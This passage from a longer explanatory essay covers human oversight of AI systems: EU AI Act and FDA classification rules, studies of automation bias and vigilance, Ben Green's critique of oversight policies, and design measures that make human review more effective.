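A system can become high-risk in two ways. One is through product safety law, which applies when the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a component can count as a safety component because of its purpose or because its failure would endanger people or property.

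A thermostat that learns a household's routine normally meets neither test, because its failure causes only discomfort or higher bills. But software that tunes the flame in a gas boiler counts as a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save fuel. The draft adds that smart locks and thermostats can also qualify, depending on their design and foreseeable use, especially by children and vulnerable people. This matters for the frail person whose bedroom heating goes off after a misheard command. The provider can't avoid this classification just by advertising the thermostat as a convenience.

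The other way is for the system's use to be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes remote biometric identification and emotion recognition. The table combines some of the draft examples in the European Commission's *Biometrics* with examples from the product rules.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat that learns a routine | Normally no | A fault causes discomfort or higher bills |
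| Watch that infers the wearer's mood from voice and heart rate | Yes | It recognises emotions, even if only the wearer sees the result |
| Face or voice recognition that lets registered residents into a home | No | They agreed to register and present themselves at the door |
| Software that identifies a suspected burglar from footage of private property | Yes | It identifies someone who takes no active part |
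| Car camera that detects a drowsy driver | Not as emotion recognition | Fatigue is a physical state |

A system that only detects guns doesn't identify anyone, so the two-person rule for biometric matches would not cover it, although another part of the Act might. A watch that calls for help after a fall has a safety purpose, so its status depends on whether the law requires an outside assessment of the watch.

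Insulin-dosing software is a much clearer candidate, because the EU's medical device law is among the product laws the Act lists, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where. The amendment also moved machinery to a group of products that Article 14 doesn't govern directly. If a warehouse exoskeleton counts as machinery, its oversight requirements will come through machinery law instead.

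Article 14 also fits some homes awkwardly, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as the daughter who monitors her mother's movements. The manufacturer of a high-risk home system would still have to design it for oversight, but the Act would not require the daughter to train herself, assign an overseer or listen to her mother.

### When the duties begin

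The Commission proposed the amendment in 2025. It was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, most of which had been due to begin in August 2026.

| Route to high-risk status | Date Article 14 starts to apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
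| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still gave the 2027 date for another Annex III duty, assessing the effects on people's rights. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality.

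Many products will be exempt from the duties even after these dates, because a system already on the market has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A mood-tracking watch that goes on sale in mid-2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. Regulators will have to decide how large a software update must be to count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

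### How the FDA divides health products

The FDA sorts health technology mainly by what its maker intends it to do and how much harm it could cause. Under its general wellness policy, the agency leaves low-risk products for a healthy lifestyle largely alone. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that software that only encourages general health isn't legally a medical device, while software that links a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk of a chronic disease may be one. The FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules for the second kind, but that choice is easier to reverse than a legal exemption.

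The January 2026 version of the policy is more permissive towards wearables. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), it covers non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose and similar measurements, provided the readings are for wellness only, create no safety risk and do not replace an authorised medical device. The policy is meant for uses such as checking a watch's glucose estimate out of curiosity about breakfast, not for setting an insulin dose.

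Marketing can change a product's regulatory category. In July 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter to the wearable company WHOOP over its "Blood Pressure Insights" feature. According to the National Law Review, the agency objected that WHOOP lacked clearance or approval for the feature, and cited claims about daily blood pressure estimates and "medical grade" insights. Buyers who see "medical grade" have more reason to act on a number without checking it, even though the wording doesn't change the wristband's sensors.

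A separate exemption covers software that helps clinicians make decisions. Congress created it in 2016, and the current guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Faegre Drinker (2026) set out:

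1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from sensors and diagnostic tests.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition matters because the clinician's check replaces the regulator's. If a program recommends halving a drug dose and shows the patient's kidney test and the guideline it applied, a doctor can review both and disagree with the recommendation. If the program instead gives a risk score of 0.83 based on hundreds of measurements, the doctor can accept or reject the score but can hardly check it, so someone else needs to have tested the software beforehand.

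According to another article in the National Law Review, the FDA recommends that the software list its purpose, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how its makers developed and validated the algorithm. It should also show relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. Because this information helps only if the clinician has time to use it, the agency considers how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises the guidance for not defining when a decision becomes "time-critical", and notes that it doesn't discuss tools for patients and consumers.

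The 2026 guidance also relaxed a limit on exempt software, which previously had to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA now won't enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. This saves doctors from reading pointless alternatives, but it also makes it easier for them to agree without thinking, so the fourth condition now matters more.

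Most of the health devices in the earlier cases can't use this exemption. A watch that detects atrial fibrillation and a pump that doses insulin both analyse sensor signals and deal directly with the wearer, so they need FDA clearance or approval as medical devices, however good their explanations are.

### People who stop checking

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students performed a simulated flying task with instruments that were always accurate. Some also had an automated aid that usually told them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

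The aid made people worse at catching the events it missed, but it may still have been useful. Suppose an aid catches 94 of every 100 events and people respond to all of those. If they also catch 59 percent of the other six, they handle about 97.5 events, almost the same as without help, and with less effort. An engineer who expected people to catch 97 percent of the events the aid missed would have predicted 99.8.

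Students in a simulator have little at stake and little training, but Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
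|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 | 20 |
| Moderately experienced | 81 | 25 |
| Very experienced | 82 | 46 |

In this experiment, experience more than doubled the radiologists' chance of resisting bad advice, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong incorrect. The exact figures won't carry over to a clinic, because that group had only five radiologists and they would soon stop trusting a real tool that was wrong a quarter of the time. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that professional training alone satisfies a requirement for independent review.

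### Watching for something that rarely happens

Norman Mackworth studied long periods of monitoring in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force became concerned about radar operators who missed submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key when it made an occasional double step. In a two-hour session, they missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

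Reliable automation can make monitoring worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people carry out two flight tasks by hand while automation handled a third. People detected about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four in five when it alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring was their only task, they monitored well in both conditions. An overseer with other duties, such as a principal or a nurse, resembles the people with three tasks.

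Rarity also affects people who look at one picture at a time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything give up the search sooner. The reviewers of school gun alerts rarely see a real gun either. Their task is easier because they look at an enlarged picture of a single object, but they may still reject real guns more often than they would in a training session where half the pictures show one.

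### When two are worse than one

These experiments concentrate on failures. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked more broadly in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooling 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Average difference |
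|---|---|
| Human with AI, compared with the human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when the human alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone was better than the human | −0.54 |

On average, AI therefore helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one of the pooled experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, while together they reached 69 percent. In another, people classified bird pictures correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. People who are good at a task seem better able to tell when the AI is wrong, which would explain the difference.

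The type of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when choosing between options, and slightly better than either partner when creating something. However, only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation, and that gain could be due to chance. Explanations from the AI made no reliable difference, which is a problem for any rule that relies on them.

The comparison with the better partner is demanding. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower average performance if the doctor prevents the rare fatal mistake. But the result does show that adding a person does not always make a system safer.

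### What stronger models change

The experiments Vaccaro's group pooled mostly predate capable chatbots. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six diagnostic cases along with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 percent, while the doctors given advice without errors scored 85 percent. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but this right to override it did not prevent the errors from lowering their scores.

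Members of the public struggled to benefit from good advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess. Chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. Users often left out important details and didn't always pick the right answer from those the chatbot offered, problems that wouldn't have shown up if the AI and the person had been tested separately.

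Human review may not remove discrimination. In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

Relying on a system can also weaken the skills people need to oversee it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

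These studies used models that are now well behind the best available. Better models make fewer mistakes, which sounds as if it should make the overseer's job easier. Suppose an AI is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer catches a share c of its errors, but also wrongly overturns a share w of its correct answers. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a reviewer corrects 50 percent of an AI's errors (c) and spoils 2 percent of its correct answers (w). If the AI is wrong 20 times in 100, the reviewer removes ten errors and adds 1.6, leaving about 12. If the AI is wrong twice in 100, the same reviewer removes one error and adds almost two, leaving about three. Review makes the second AI's results worse because there are only two errors to fix and 98 correct answers to spoil.

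However, it may be wrong to count all errors equally. Cancelling a false gun alert at a school is not comparable to cancelling a real one. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary override, the second reviewer still does more good than harm. An organisation needs to estimate all three shares, and the harm from each kind of error, before it can say whether a human check helps. It should measure them again when it installs a new model.

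### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reviews 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that such rules can do harm, even though they look like a safeguard.

1. Policies permit governments to use algorithms in serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
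2. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what those policies expect.
3. The promise of oversight therefore gives false reassurance, and makes it easier to adopt systems that are too flawed to use.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the overseer instead of the officials who chose the system and the company that built it.

The first premise describes the policies accurately, but it fits Article 14 less well, because that article sets one of several duties for high-risk systems, including ones on data and accuracy.

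The evidence supports the second premise for tasks like the radiologists', but supports it less well as a general claim. People improved on the AI when they were better at the task, and the monitoring service for Baltimore County's schools removed 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. Whether oversight works depends on the task, so a policy with the same oversight requirement for every task will be wrong for some.

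Green's third premise is plausible but harder to test. Proving it would mean showing that officials buy worse systems when a rule requires human review than they would without that rule. Without it, some systems might be banned, but others might be used with nobody checking them.

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a collision. The Tariff Agent's users blamed themselves, which shows how readily people accept this role. The law can counter this. Article 14 requires the provider to design for oversight, and the students' lawsuit over the Kenwood stop names the company and the county as well as individual officials. A reviewer with ten seconds per alert and no authority to slow the queue should not be blamed for a predictable mistake.

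Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it. He doesn't conclude that humans should leave the process.

### Reasons to keep an overseer

Accuracy is only one reason for involving a person. Someone who has lost a benefit or been stopped by police may want to explain information the system lacked, and needs to reach a person who can change the outcome. Being able to challenge a decision in this way, called contestability, can be worth having even if the official nearly always agrees with the machine. Unlike software, a named official can also answer to a court or an electorate for a decision.

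These replies support a narrower form of oversight than the rules often suggest, in which someone hears objections and has the power to act on them, rather than approving hundreds of outputs that nobody has disputed. They also don't justify using a system that is too inaccurate, since the right to complain after an armed search is a poor substitute for avoiding the search.

The other reply is that designers can improve oversight. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* stresses that overseers need AI literacy, training and authority, but the way a system presents its output matters too. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding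 an explanation did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction may remove them.

In a follow-up to their flight experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This gives some support for holding overseers accountable, provided they have the time and information to do better.

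Airports test how well screeners spot rare threats by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. When a screener presses a button to report a weapon, the system reveals that it was fictitious, and the airport can track how many weapons its staff miss. A monitoring centre for gun alerts could do the same, as long as the software blocked every test image from reaching the police. The centre could also mix in pictures of phones and crisp packets to measure unnecessary alarms, and compare results at the start and end of a shift. If reviewers missed too many guns after an hour, the centre could try shorter shifts.
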